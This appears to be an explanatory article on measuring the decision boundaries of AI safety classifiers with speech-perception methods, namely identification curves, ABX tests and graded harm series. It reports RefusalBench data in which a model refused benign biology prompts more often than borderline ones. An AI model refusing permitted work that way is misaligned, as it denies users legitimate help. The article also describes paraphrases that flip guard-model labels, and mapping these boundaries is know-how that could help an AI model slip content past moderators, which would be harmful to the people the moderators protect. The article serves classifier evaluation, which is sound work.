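# Identification and ABX discrimination tests for mapping the decision boundary of a safety classifier

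## Safety classifiers and the speech experiments behind the method

In the 1950s, speech researchers paired two tasks, identification and ABX discrimination, to study how people sort sounds into categories. In the identification task, a listener names each sound in a finely graded series. In the ABX task, the listener hears two different sounds, A and B, then a third, X, that repeats one of them, and says which one it repeats. Identification shows where in the series the name changes, and ABX measures how well people can tell neighbouring sounds apart there and elsewhere in the series. Neither task requires sounds or a human listener, so a researcher could give both to a safety classifier, which is a model that judges whether a prompt or response breaks a content policy.

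### From text to label

Safety classifiers, also called "guard models" or "moderators", usually check what users send to a chatbot, what the chatbot is about to reply, or both. In *A Multi-Perspective Benchmark and Moderation Model for Evaluating Safety and Adversarial Robustness*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2026) compare their own moderator, GGuard, with popular ones such as OpenAI's Moderation API, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. They define moderation as a function that takes a piece of text and returns labels: "safe" or "unsafe", along with a kind of harm, such as hate speech, sexism or violence. Their experiments focus on the safe/unsafe verdict, which is what "label" will mean from here on.

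Between the text and the label come steps that a user never sees. The model splits the text into tokens (words and fragments of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers, a vector of activations, which is its internal state at that layer. After the last layer a typical classifier produces one raw number for "unsafe" and one for "safe". Call the difference between them *d*, counting it as positive when "unsafe" is ahead. The score, meaning the probability that the classifier gives to "unsafe", is then

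score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)).

Designs vary, and some classifiers compute a separate score for each kind of harm, but the steps are much the same. In the last step, the system compares the score with a threshold that the operator picks, and labels the input unsafe if the score reaches it.

Suppose someone asks which household cleaners give off toxic fumes when mixed, and the classifier gives the question a score of 0.62. The system blocks the question if the threshold is 0.5 but lets it through if the threshold is 0.7. The model does the same computation in both cases, and *d* is about 0.49. The operator has only moved the cutoff from *d* = 0 to *d* ≈ 0.85. The decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the label changes, therefore depends on both the model and the threshold, and an operator can shift it without retraining anything.

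The label also discards information. With the threshold still at 0.5, requests that score 0.51 and 0.98 are both labeled "unsafe", and someone who sees only the labels can't tell that the scores are so different. These requests are a within-category pair, meaning two different inputs that share a label. Requests that score 0.49 and 0.51 are a cross-boundary pair, because they get opposite labels even though their scores are nearly the same.

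The usual tests of moderators are not much help here. Machlovi and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 0.83 for GGuard on prompts, against 0.64 for OpenAI's moderator and 0.61 for Llama Guard 3. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that deserved the flag with the share of deserving items that were flagged, and macro-F1 averages it over the classes.) These scores rank moderators by how often they agree with human labels across a large mixed collection of examples. Two moderators with the same F1 could still switch from "safe" to "unsafe" at quite different points on the way from a mild request to a dangerous one. Machlovi and colleagues also complain that the labels in existing benchmarks often don't grade how harmful an input is, and without such grades there is no series of inputs along which to look for the switch.

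### Voice onset time

Speech researchers had a series of sounds to work with, and the standard example runs from *beach* to *peach*. To make either opening consonant, a speaker closes the lips and then releases them, and at some point the vocal folds begin to vibrate. Voice onset time is the interval between the release and the start of the vibration. It is the main cue that separates English /b/ from /p/. The slashes mark phonemes, the sound categories that a language uses to tell words apart. In *Don't force it! Gradient speech categorization calls for continuous categorization tasks*, Apfelbaum, Kutlu and colleagues (2022) put /b/ near 0 milliseconds and /p/ near 40, with the boundary at around 20.

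These numbers are approximate and vary slightly between studies. Kutlu, Chiu and McMurray (2022), in *Moving away from deficiency models*, place /p/ nearer 60 milliseconds but keep the boundary at 20. In the brain-recording study *Transformation of a temporal speech cue to a spatial neural code* (2020), participants listened to six synthetic syllables with voice onset times 10 milliseconds apart. They mostly heard /ba/ at 0, 10 and 20 milliseconds and /pa/ at 30, 40 and 50, so the boundary was between 20 and 30.

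Voice onset time varies continuously, but listeners switch from one name for a sound to another over a narrow range of values. Lisker and Abramson showed this in 1970 with a continuum, an ordered series that changes in small steps along one dimension. According to the Oxford phonetics summary *Some Speech Perception Experiments*, they synthesized syllables with 37 voice onset times, from 150 milliseconds before the release to 150 after it. Most steps were 10 milliseconds, but they used 5-millisecond steps between −10 and +50 to get finer detail around the English boundary. Twelve speakers of American English, eight of Thai and five of Latin American Spanish listened to the syllables. For a contrast between two phonemes, the percentage of one name plotted against voice onset time formed an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. At the 50% point, listeners were no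 better than chance at naming the sound.

The choice of three languages also matters because a boundary depends on the listener as well as the sounds. Thai has some three-way contrasts where English has only two categories, so a Thai listener needs two boundaries over a range of sounds where an English listener needs one. Researchers therefore have to measure a boundary by testing listeners, since they cannot determine it from the recordings alone.

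### The 1957 experiment

An S-shaped naming curve doesn't show what people hear on its flat parts. In *The Discrimination of Speech Sounds Within and Across Phoneme Boundaries*, Liberman, Harris, Hoffman and Griffith (1957) addressed this by asking whether a listener tells two sounds apart better when a phoneme boundary runs between them than when both belong to one phoneme, with the acoustic difference about equal in the two cases. They expected so, partly because of the common experience of learning a new language.

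Liberman's group used a continuum that ran from /b/ through /d/ to /g/ and varied the second formant transition rather than voice onset time. Formants are the resonances of the vocal tract, which appear as dark bands on a spectrogram (a picture of sound energy by frequency and time). The bands bend quickly as the mouth opens from a consonant into a vowel, and these bends are the transitions. Earlier work at Haskins Laboratories, where the group did its research, had shown that listeners use the transitions to identify consonants, although they are so brief that they might seem to be only a by-product of moving the tongue and lips. Delattre, Liberman and Cooper reported in 1955 that the best /b/, /d/ and /g/ came from second formants that seemed to start from about 720, 1,800 and 3,000 hertz.

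The "pattern playback" synthesizer at Haskins used an optical reading head to turn the light and dark areas of a spectrogram into sound, and it worked on spectrograms drawn by hand. A researcher could therefore slightly change the bend of a syllable's second formant without changing anything else, which no human speaker can do reliably.

The result was a series of fourteen equally spaced syllables. In the naming task, listeners called the first few syllables /b/, switched rather abruptly to /d/ around number 4, and switched again to /g/ around numbers 9 and 10. *Categorical perception* (Goldstone and Hendrickson, 2009), a review of the field, reprints the original curves.

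For the ABX task, the experimenters paired syllables one, two or three steps apart in the same series. Fourteen syllables allow thirteen one-step pairs, twelve two-step pairs and eleven three-step pairs. Because the steps were equal, all pairs of a given step size had the same physical difference, but only some crossed a phoneme boundary. If discrimination depended only on the acoustic difference, accuracy should be roughly the same for all pairs of a given step size. A listener who guessed would be right half the time.

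Larger steps made the task easier. At all three step sizes, accuracy peaked near the boundaries where the same listeners had switched from one name to another.

Liberman and colleagues calculated what the ABX scores should be if listeners could use only the names they gave the sounds. A listener who hears A and B both as /d/, and remembers nothing else about them, has to guess at X, while a listener who hears /b/ and then /d/ should always get it right. For pairs that listeners name differently only some of the time, a short formula converts the naming percentages into an expected ABX score.

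The discrimination results predicted from the 1957 naming data had the right shape, with peaks roughly in the right places, but the predicted level was less accurate. Goldstone and Hendrickson note that listeners in such experiments generally do better than their naming alone predicts, which means that they have some further information about the sound. Apfelbaum and colleagues add that few studies found true chance performance within a category, even though performance there was poor. The excess over prediction is the part of the 1957 result that bears most directly on whether listeners retain anything about a sound besides its name.

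### The strong claim, and why it took two tasks

This pattern is called categorical perception, a term that covers both a modest claim and a strong one. The modest claim is that people tell things apart more reliably across a category boundary than within a category, when the physical difference is the same. The 1957 peaks support that. The strong claim is that people can tell items apart only as well as their labels allow, so the naming data predict discrimination completely. On this view, a listener who hears a voice onset time of 0, 10 or 15 milliseconds discards that detail almost at once and keeps only the category /b/. Goldstone and Hendrickson say that experiments rarely support the strong claim.

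Naming alone could not have tested it, because someone who must answer "b" or "p" cannot report that a sound was a poor /b/. Kutlu and colleagues give the example of a listener to whom a sound near the boundary seems about 60% like /b/. If that listener always gives the likelier answer, the naming curve is a sharp step even though the underlying impression is graded. A classifier with a threshold works the same way. The question about cleaning products scored 0.62, so at a threshold of 0.5 it will be labelled "unsafe" every time, just like a request that scored 0.99. We should expect a threshold to produce a steep switch in the labels even when the underlying score is graded, so the switch is not evidence that the score is all-or-nothing.

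Discrimination tests seemed to avoid the problem, because a listener can match X with A or B without naming anything. Researchers therefore took the ABX score to show what people hear before they name it. The two tasks would then measure different things, and a close match between their results would mean that the category is already present in what people hear. Kutlu and colleagues illustrate the pattern with two pairs of voice onset times, each 20 milliseconds apart. Sounds at 40 and 60 milliseconds are both /p/ and hard to tell apart, while sounds at 10 and 30 milliseconds fall on opposite sides of the boundary and are easy to tell apart.

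Vowels show that the second task can add something. According to *Some Speech Perception Experiments*, people name vowels along a continuum in much the same way as consonants, but their discrimination is less sharply tied to the boundary. An investigator with only the naming curves would have put vowels and consonants in the same box. (Whether ABX really bypasses naming is another matter, and later researchers came to doubt it.)

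### Two questions for a safety classifier

Applied to moderation, the two tasks examine where the classifier's boundary lies along a series of inputs that runs from harmless to harmful, and whether the classifier still distinguishes internally between inputs on the same side of that boundary.

A policy might allow general information about a poison but forbid instructions for using it on someone. An operator would like to know whether the classifier's boundary falls at roughly that point, well before it, or after it.

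Losing differences can be a good thing. The same phoneme varies with the speaker, the speaking rate and the neighbouring sounds, and a listener has to recognize it anyway. Goldstone and Hendrickson compare categorical perception to digital electronics, which tolerate small variations in voltage that don't affect the message. A moderator likewise ought to ignore a change of spelling or a "please", but losing differences in severity causes problems. If a classifier registers only "unsafe" once a request has crossed the boundary, staff cannot use it to decide which blocked requests to review first, and raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 will not reliably release the milder ones. The label alone is not enough to tell whether severity has been lost, because the score might preserve severity when the label does not, and the internal state might preserve a difference that the score has dropped.

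Apparently nobody has yet published a study that runs both identification and ABX tests on a content-safety classifier, so the case for doing so has to draw on the speech literature and related work with language models. The analogy with speech is imperfect. Liberman's group could redraw one band on a spectrogram and know how far it had moved. The harmfulness of a sentence can't be varied by a known amount in this way, and rewording a request to make it more dangerous will usually change its length, vocabulary or topic as well.

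## Building a graded series of inputs from harmless to harmful

A continuum is useful only if its items are in the right order, the experimenter knows how big each step is, and nothing but harmfulness changes between items. If the order is wrong, the place where the label changes means very little. If the step sizes are unknown, the experimenter can't fairly compare a within-category pair with a cross-boundary pair, because one pair might be further apart. And if length or topic changes together with harmfulness, any of the three could have changed the label.

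### What a synthesizer does for sound

A synthesizer can change one property of a sound in equal steps while holding others constant. Zuk, Ozernov-Palchik and colleagues (2013), in *Enhanced Syllable Discrimination Thresholds in Musicians*, made eleven syllables from /ga/ to /ka/ by raising the voice onset time from 0 to 50 milliseconds in 5-millisecond steps. Every syllable lasted 200 milliseconds, and its pitch fell from 120 to 90 hertz.

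Even in speech, it is a slight simplification to say that a series varies along one dimension. *Contextual F0 cues can outweigh talker F0 cues in fricative perception* describes an eight-step series between the Dutch consonants /s/ and /ʃ/ (roughly "s" and "sh"), made by shaping white noise around five frequency peaks. The average, spread and skew of the sound's frequencies all changed along the series, although the researchers had set all of those values themselves.

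Harm can't be increased in equal measured steps, the way a speech sound can be lengthened by five milliseconds. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used five levels of request about money to test whether a chatbot's refusals follow the severity of the user's intent. The illustrative version starts with setting a monthly budget, followed by dodging a bank fee, keeping cash deposits under the reporting threshold, hiding income from the tax authority and laundering the proceeds of an illegal sale. The aim was to keep the surface form as close as possible, and all five requests begin with "Help me". But apart from that and a few small words like "my" and "the", no word appears twice. The requests are 9, 13, 12, 9 and 8 words long, and "illegal" appears only in the last. A classifier that reacted only to "launder" and "illegal" would therefore classify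 the most harmful request correctly. It's also unknown whether the step from bank fees to cash deposits is as large as the step from tax evasion to laundering.

Keeping the topic constant is easier with two texts than with five. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that name the same event or institution. The harmless prompt asks for a factual explanation, and the harmful one asks the model to advocate or persuade. These make good cross-boundary pairs, but a graded series also needs intermediate prompts.

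### Rubric tiers

The easiest way to put texts on a scale is to define levels in words and sort the texts into them. *BingoGuard* (2025) defines severity levels 1 to 4 for each harmful topic. The criteria include whether a response is meant to educate or to cause harm, whether it comments on harmful behaviour or gives instructions for it, and how many people it could affect. A response can therefore reach a higher level for quite different reasons.

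A middle tier of harm can group together inputs that differ in several ways. In *ReasoningShield*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a moderator to check reasoning traces, the working-out that some models write before they answer. They label traces 0 for safe, 0.5 for "potentially harmful" and 1 for harmful. A trace belongs at 0.5 if it hints at a harmful method but leaves out the details someone would need to carry it out, and at 1 if it gives usable instructions. The full criteria place a trace at 0.5 if it falls short of level 1 in specificity, completeness, severity or actionability, and annotators also have to weigh the user's intent and the context. Level 0.5 can therefore include both a vague outline of something terrible and a fairly complete guide to something minor. There is no basis for placing these two at the same point on a scale from harmless to harmful, or for assuming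 that either is halfway along it.

The larger of the two ReasoningShield models reached an F1 of 93.0% on the safe level, 82.4% on the potentially harmful level and 91.9% on the harmful level. Some of that dip is expected, since a model can misjudge a middle level in either direction. But traces wrongly rated safe often involved deception or misinformation, where the judgement took outside knowledge, while those wrongly rated harmful were often about cybersecurity and had an educational or simulated framing. These errors look more like the result of combining several dimensions into one scale than like random errors around a midpoint. The test set was also easier than real use, because Li and colleagues dropped any trace on which no two of their three annotators agreed.

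A good rubric might put the inputs in the right order, but it can't determine how far apart they are in severity. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, divides a scale from 0 to 100 into five severity tiers of 20 points each, a convenient choice that isn't based on measured distances between the tiers.

Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) present some evidence in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* that moving up one rank does not always add the same amount of severity. They surveyed 1,696 people in eight countries about 66 kinds of harmful content, showing each person half of them. Participants said how much they would fine whoever posted the content and how much Facebook should spend to remove it at once, and could enter any number. In every country, average severity grew exponentially with rank. If severity rose by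 half at each step of a nine-text series, the ninth text would be about 26 times as severe as the first, and the rise from the eighth to the ninth would be about 17 times the rise from the first to the second.

Money is an odd measure. One answer was a fine of 10^17 dollars, and Jiang and colleagues had to cap the top 5% of responses, so I wouldn't rely on the exact shape of the curve.

But a five-point scale couldn't have shown growth like that. The countries also disagreed about which content was worse, so a scale built in one country may not keep its order in another.

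### Ratings and comparisons

People can rate each text directly instead of sorting texts into tiers. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, write eleven versions of each of 5,692 prompts, at harm levels from 0.0 to 1.0. They picked 150 of the results, and 100 people rated every one from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and one about trafficking children marked the top. The Spearman correlation between the model's levels and the human ratings was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical order. *PluriHarms* presents this as support for its method, which is reasonable for a large, varied benchmark, but the correlation is too weak for building a continuum. At most two of the 150 prompts came from the same original, so the figure mostly compares prompts on different topics and doesn't show how well the model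 ordered the versions of a single prompt. People also disagreed most at levels 0.4 to 0.8, where a safety boundary could easily fall.

Agreement can fall almost to chance when there are fewer raters and no worked examples to anchor them. For *Farsight* (2024), a tool that warns developers about possible harms from their AI applications, seven raters judged the severity of 895 harms on a four-point scale, with three raters per harm. Their average weighted kappa was 0.09, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This may be partly because people use scales differently. *You are an expert annotator* (2024) points out that annotators favour different parts of a scale, and that one annotator may reinterpret the numbers after seeing more examples.

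One remedy is to keep the ratings and correct for the raters. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, asked more than 11,000 people ten questions about social media comments, on matters such as insult, dehumanization and violence. They then fitted a Rasch model, which treats each answer as the result of several separate quantities:

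log odds of answer *k* over answer *k* − 1 = comment's score − question's difficulty − rater's reluctance − extra difficulty of answer *k*.

A comment's score then doesn't depend on whether its raters were harsh or lenient. The resulting scale runs from supportive speech to calls for genocide, and the distance between two scores is meaningful. Kennedy and colleagues had theorized eight levels, but the reliability of the scores suggested that only five or six could be distinguished.

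The other remedy is to ask people which of two texts is worse instead of asking for numbers. Best–worst scaling is a quicker variant that shows people four texts and asks for the most and least extreme, which settles the order of five of the six possible pairs. *Ruddit* (2021) used it to score the offensiveness of Reddit comments. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) compared the method with ratings on the sentiment of 3,207 English terms and found that three best–worst annotations per term gave scores as reliable as ten ratings.

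The Bradley–Terry model turns such comparisons into distances. As *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) sets it out, each text *i* has a positive strength *a*ᵢ, and the chance that a judge puts *i* above *j* is

P(*i* above *j*) = *a*ᵢ / (*a*ᵢ + *a*ⱼ).

Write *s* for the natural logarithm of *a*, and this becomes

ln[P / (1 − P)] = *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ.

The distance between two texts is the log odds that judges call one worse than the other.

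Suppose 60 of 100 judges find text B worse than text A, and 90 of 100 find text C worse than B. The distance from A to B is ln(60/40), or about 0.41, and from B to C it is ln(90/10), or about 2.20. The second step is more than five times as large as the first, even though a rubric might have numbered the texts 1, 2 and 3. Thurstone's older model uses the normal curve instead and gives distances of about 0.25 and 1.28, which is again a ratio of about five.

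The example can also be used to check whether one scale is enough. If it is, the distance from A to C should be 2.60, and about 93% of judges should find C worse than A. If only 75% do, some of them are probably attending to something else, and the three texts can't all be placed on a single scale.

One limit of the method is that the log odds are infinite if all 100 judges agree. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) therefore restricts such scaling to differences small enough that judges vary in their answers, so experimenters should mostly compare near neighbours. The scale also has no zero, because adding the same amount to every position changes none of the predictions. It can show that B is a little worse than A, but not that A is harmless. A large distance means that people reliably agree on which text is worse, not necessarily that one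 is much more harmful.

### Who should set the scale

A language model could do all this judging in minutes, and for some purposes it should. For example, *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) fits the Bradley–Terry model to a language model's comparisons of harmful actions, because the aim is to learn which actions that model rates as worse.

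The same approach is circular when testing a classifier. If we choose nine texts that the classifier scores at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and the threshold is 0.5, the label will switch at the fifth text regardless of the texts' content. A very strict classifier and a very lax one would both appear to have their boundary in the middle.

Using a different model with similar training is a less obvious version of the same mistake. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, gave Kennedy and colleagues' ten questions to nine language models and built a scale from the answers. This scale ordered the comments much as the human scale did (Spearman correlation 0.916), but it placed the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide much further apart, so the two scales differed most at the severe end. The answer options for those questions also did not work as an ordered series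 of steps, even though the models agreed well with one another about violence. Agreement among models is therefore poor evidence that their scale is sound.

The remaining option is to have people compare how harmful the texts are, preferably people from the population that the policy is supposed to serve. Their judgments aren't a neutral scale like milliseconds. If nearly everyone sees a threat as different in kind from an insult, their comparisons will put a wide gap between the two. An experimenter who fills that gap with intermediate texts to make the steps equal may hide a jump that occurs in both the judges' comparisons and the classifier's output. The results can show that the classifier's output changes faster at some point than the judges' perception of harm, but not that it changes faster than harm itself.

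### Nine steps from criticism to threat

The running example from here on is a series of short messages to someone about their work. At each step, the message does the following:

1. calls the work poor and gives a reason;
2. calls it worthless and gives no reason;
3. blames the result on the person's carelessness;
4. says that the person is no good at the job;
5. insults the person's intelligence;
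6. hopes that the person loses their job;
7. hopes that the person gets hurt;
8. hints that the writer might hurt them;
9. says outright that the writer will.

Each of the nine steps has 20 matched versions, which makes 180 messages. One version is about a colleague's sales report, another about a cook's soup, and another about a builder's roof repair. In each version, the first sentence gives the name and setting and stays the same at every step. Only the second sentence changes, and its length varies by at most a word or two.

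Every name and setting appears once at every step, so neither can explain a change in the label from one step to the next. Balancing the names matters because a name can suggest a group, and Sachdeva and Boudol found that how readily their models labeled a comment hateful often depended on which group it targeted.

The order above is provisional until people have judged it. Comparing steps one or two apart gives 15 pairs of steps, and with 20 versions that is 300 comparisons. If ten people make each comparison, every pair of steps gets 200 judgements, and a result of 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. The steps needn't be equally spaced as long as their positions are known, because the experimenter can plot the classifier's labels against those positions instead of the numbers 1 to 9.

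Even then, the series varies in more than harmfulness. It moves from the work to the person to physical harm, and many policies treat harassment and violence as separate categories. Words for injury can hardly appear before step 7. An experimenter could avoid these problems by using only threats and varying how definite they are, but then nothing in the series would be harmless.

### Control series

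Since the wording can't stay fixed in the main series, the experimenter needs a second series in which the wording changes but the severity doesn't. The experimenter could rewrite the message from step 2 eight times, from formal to slangy, changing about as many words at each step as in the main series. The same judges should then split close to 50–50 when asked which of two rewrites is worse. If the classifier's label still flips across these rewrites, wording may also contribute to the flip in the main series. Length should be checked separately. *Safety for Whom?* provides an example, reporting refusal rates for each of four ranges of prompt length.

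Another series should have no expected boundary. It could run from warm praise of someone's work to lukewarm praise, with judges confirming the order and the distances as before. Every message is plainly safe, so any switch to "unsafe" is a false alarm, and the series shows how much the classifier's responses vary when no boundary is involved. A harder version would put alarming words into harmless settings. *Safety for Whom?* gives examples such as "shoot" in competitive gaming and "liquidate" in venture capital.

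## Finding the boundary with an identification curve

The experimenter runs the identification task by submitting all 180 messages in the work series, 20 versions at each of nine steps, to the classifier and recording the labels. Suppose the shares labelled unsafe at steps 1 to 9 are 0, 0, 0, 0.05, 0.30, 0.70, 0.95, 1 and 1. (These numbers are invented, as are all later results for this series.) At step 5, where the messages insult someone's intelligence, the classifier flags 6 of the 20.

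### Fitting the curve

The standard formula for a curve of this shape is the logistic function:

P(unsafe | *x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*x* − *x*₀))).

Here *x* is a position in the series, and P(unsafe | *x*) is the share of messages at that position that the classifier labels unsafe. At *x* = *x*₀ the exponent is zero and the share is one half, so *x*₀ is the crossover point. The slope, *k*, sets how quickly the label changes on either side of it. In log odds the formula becomes a straight line:

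ln[P / (1 − P)] = *k*(*x* − *x*₀).

Each step up the series therefore multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by e^*k*.

The invented shares are symmetrical about the midpoint between steps 5 and 6, so the crossover is 5.5. The log odds are −0.85 at step 5 and 0.85 at step 6, which makes *k* about 1.7. Fitting all nine shares gives about 2.0, because the shares further out are slightly closer to 0 and 1 than they would be with a slope of 1.7. With 20 messages per step, the standard error of *k* is about 0.35, so the difference between the two estimates is within sampling error. Both estimates are per numbered step; on the judges' scale, *k* would be per unit of that scale.

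Maximum likelihood is the usual way to fit the curve. It finds the *x*₀ and *k* that make the observed labels most probable. This method is very sensitive to odd results at the flat ends. *The psychometric function I* (Wichmann and Hill, 2000) gives the example of an observer trying to detect a faint visual stimulus, with 50 trials at each of six strengths. The observer makes no mistakes at the highest strength until the last trial, then blinks and guesses wrong. That one error cuts the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560. A curve that rises all the way to 1 makes an error at high strength almost impossible, so the method flattens the whole curve to make the error more probable.

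Something similar would happen if the classifier missed two of the 20 open threats at step 9. The fitted *k* would drop from about 2.0 to about 1.5, although no label near the boundary had changed. The remedy is to let the curve level off short of 0 and 1:

P(unsafe | *x*) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) / (1 + e^(−*k*(*x* − *x*₀))).

The floor, γ, is the share of plainly harmless messages that the classifier flags, and the control series of compliments gives a separate estimate of it. The ceiling is 1 − λ, where λ is the share of plainly harmful messages that the classifier misses. When Wichmann and Hill let λ vary between 0 and 0.06, the slope in their example returned to 1.062. With these limits, *x*₀ is the point halfway between the floor and ceiling, and the experimenter must calculate the 50% point separately.

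If the ceiling is below one half, there is no 50% point, but a program that assumes a ceiling of 1 will report one anyway. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with language models. They asked models yes/no questions about whether it would be wise to use some tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. They scored each action from −3 to +3 by how much closer it would bring the situation to normal, and fitted a logistic curve to each model's rate of "yes" answers. In 9 of the 21 models whose crossovers they could determine best, the rate never reached 50%, so the crossover existed only in the fitted curve. For that reason, they rely only on the sign and ranking of the crossovers.

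The slopes were questionable too. "Yes" rates mostly jumped between −1 and 0 and were flat on either side, and a step function predicted new answers as well as the logistic curve did. It's worth plotting the raw "yes" rates before trusting either number.

### Where a slope comes from

If a classifier always gives the same label to the same text, an experiment with only one text per step has no gradual curve to fit. Suppose the classifier labels steps 1 to 5 "safe" and steps 6 to 9 "unsafe". A larger *k* always fits these labels better, wherever the crossover lies between 5 and 6, so the slope has no best value. To estimate a slope, the experimenter has to use several texts per step, sample the classifier's output at random, or use the score instead of the label.

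In the running example, the variation comes from the 20 versions of each message. Suppose each version switches from "safe" to "unsafe" exactly once. The invented shares then mean that one version switches at step 4, five at step 5, eight at step 6, five at step 7 and one at step 8. The slope measures the spread of these switch points, which here is a standard deviation of about one step. It reflects how much the name and setting affect the classifier's labels, but doesn't show whether the classifier is uncertain about any particular message.

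If the versions also differ in wording, the spread may be much wider. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six guard models on paraphrases of chatbot replies. In one example, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" got a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" got 0.41, so the guard model labelled the second refusal unsafe. Among replies that a model had confidently scored as safe, fewer than 1% had a paraphrase that changed the label. Among replies confidently scored as unsafe, the figure was between 36% and 75%, depending on the model. An identification curve averaged over many wordings could therefore level off well short of 1. (The same small language model wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the meaning, so some of the flips may be its mistakes.)

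Sampling is possible when the classifier is a language model that writes its verdict as a word. The experimenter can have it draw "safe" or "unsafe" at random according to their probabilities, and repeat this many times for each message. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how random the draw is by dividing *d*, the classifier's raw lead for "unsafe" over "safe":

P("unsafe") = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*)).

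At temperature *T* = 1, the share of "unsafe" verdicts approaches the score, so repeated sampling is a slow way to estimate a number the classifier has already computed. At *T* = 0.5 the slope doubles, and near *T* = 0 the curve turns back into a jump, so the slope depends partly on a setting the experimenter picked. But when a moderator writes out its reasoning before the verdict, that reasoning can change from run to run, and no single score captures the variation.

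Even a temperature of 0 may not make the output fully repeatable. For *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts through four chatbots 20 times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At temperature 0, between 5% and 12% of prompts still got different labels across runs. Rounding differences on the graphics processors probably explain some of this variation, and inconsistent judging explains some of the rest. For one chatbot, the judge gave mixed labels to 9 of the 154 prompts whose five replies were identical.

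If the operator has access to the score, using it is simplest. One text per step is then enough for a curve, and *k* is how much *d* rises per step. But different texts at the same step will still give different scores. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) includes this variation in its model of how language models choose between two answers, in which each strength of evidence produces a spread of decision values instead of a single value.

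### Locating the jump with fewer queries

When each version switches only once, the experimenter can find the switch by bisection, without testing every step. Suppose the classifier labels step 1 safe and step 9 unsafe. The experimenter next tests step 5, in the middle. If step 5 is safe, the switch comes after it, so the experimenter tests step 7. If step 7 is unsafe, testing step 6 shows whether the switch comes just before or just after step 6. This takes five queries instead of nine. A series of 1,025 steps would take 12.

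Bisection misses boundaries if the label changes more than once. For example, a classifier might flag insults and talk of violence but not other kinds of ill will. It might label steps 4 and 5 unsafe, step 6 safe (the writer hopes that someone loses their job), and steps 7 to 9 unsafe. Bisection would test steps 5, 3 and 4, place the boundary between 3 and 4, and never test step 6.

*RefusalBench* (2026) found a similar dip in refusals by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It tested many models on biology prompts at three levels of risk. Across all models combined, refusals rose from benign to borderline prompts, but GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the benign prompts and only 51.9% of the borderline ones. The dip came from four subfields that involved design work. These are refusal rates over different prompts, not labels along one series, but they are a good reason not to assume that a more harmful input is always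 more likely to trigger a refusal.

Adaptive methods extend bisection to noisy answers by choosing each new item based on all the answers so far. In *ALINE* (2025), a method for deciding which data to collect next, queries clustered near the estimated crossover when the goal was to measure the crossover and slope. Queries there provide little information about the floor and ceiling and, like bisection, could easily miss a second switch further along. With only nine steps, it makes sense to test all nine and save bisection for longer series, after a full test of a few versions has shown a single switch.

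### Two classifiers with the same average

Apfelbaum and colleagues argue that the slope of the identification curve can't be used to measure how sharply a listener's categories are defined, although speech researchers have often used it that way. A steep curve may come from the listener described earlier, who always gives the likelier name, or from one who hears every small difference but applies a fixed cutoff. A shallow curve may come from a listener who answers in proportion to their impressions, calling a sound that seems 60% like /b/ a "b" on 60% of trials, or from one who hears only categories and sometimes mishears a sound near the boundary.

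Younger children have shallower naming curves than older ones, which could be mistaken for greater sensitivity to fine detail. According to Apfelbaum and colleagues, a 2018 eye-tracking study found that younger children's eye movements responded less than older children's to differences within a category. Their curves were shallow because their responses were noisy.

Classifiers can produce the same confusion. Suppose classifier A scores every message either 0.02 or 0.98, and the 20 versions switch at different steps, as described above. Classifier B's scores don't depend on names or settings, and they rise gradually in every version, with a crossover of 5.5 and a slope of 1.7. Both classifiers use a threshold of 0.5.

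| | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Step 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: share labelled unsafe | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| A: average score | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| B: share labelled unsafe | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B: average score | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.93 |

A is all-or-nothing and B is graded, but the labels make them look the other way around. Their average scores are almost identical, so the averages don't distinguish them either.

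Plotting each version separately distinguishes A from B. A's plot has 20 abrupt jumps at different places, and B's has 20 gentle curves on top of one another. The experimenter can summarize the plot by fitting *x*₀ and *k* to each version's scores, then reporting the spread of the crossovers and the typical slope. In A, the crossovers have a standard deviation of about one step, and *d* rises by nearly 8 in a single step. In B, the crossovers have no spread, and *d* rises by 1.7 per step. Most real classifiers presumably fall between these extremes.

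Apfelbaum and colleagues recommend much the same for people. Their listeners mark a point on a line between "b" and "p" instead of choosing one, which gives a graded response like the score a classifier already produces. The marks distinguish a listener who marks 60% every time from one who marks 100% on six trials out of ten and 0% on the rest. The researchers then measure how far each mark falls from the listener's average curve.

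The difference matters to an operator because raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 would make B release every message at step 6 but would not change A's labels. A's problem is instead that whether it releases a message at step 5 depends on whether the message is about soup or a roof.

### Can chatbots predict their own refusals?

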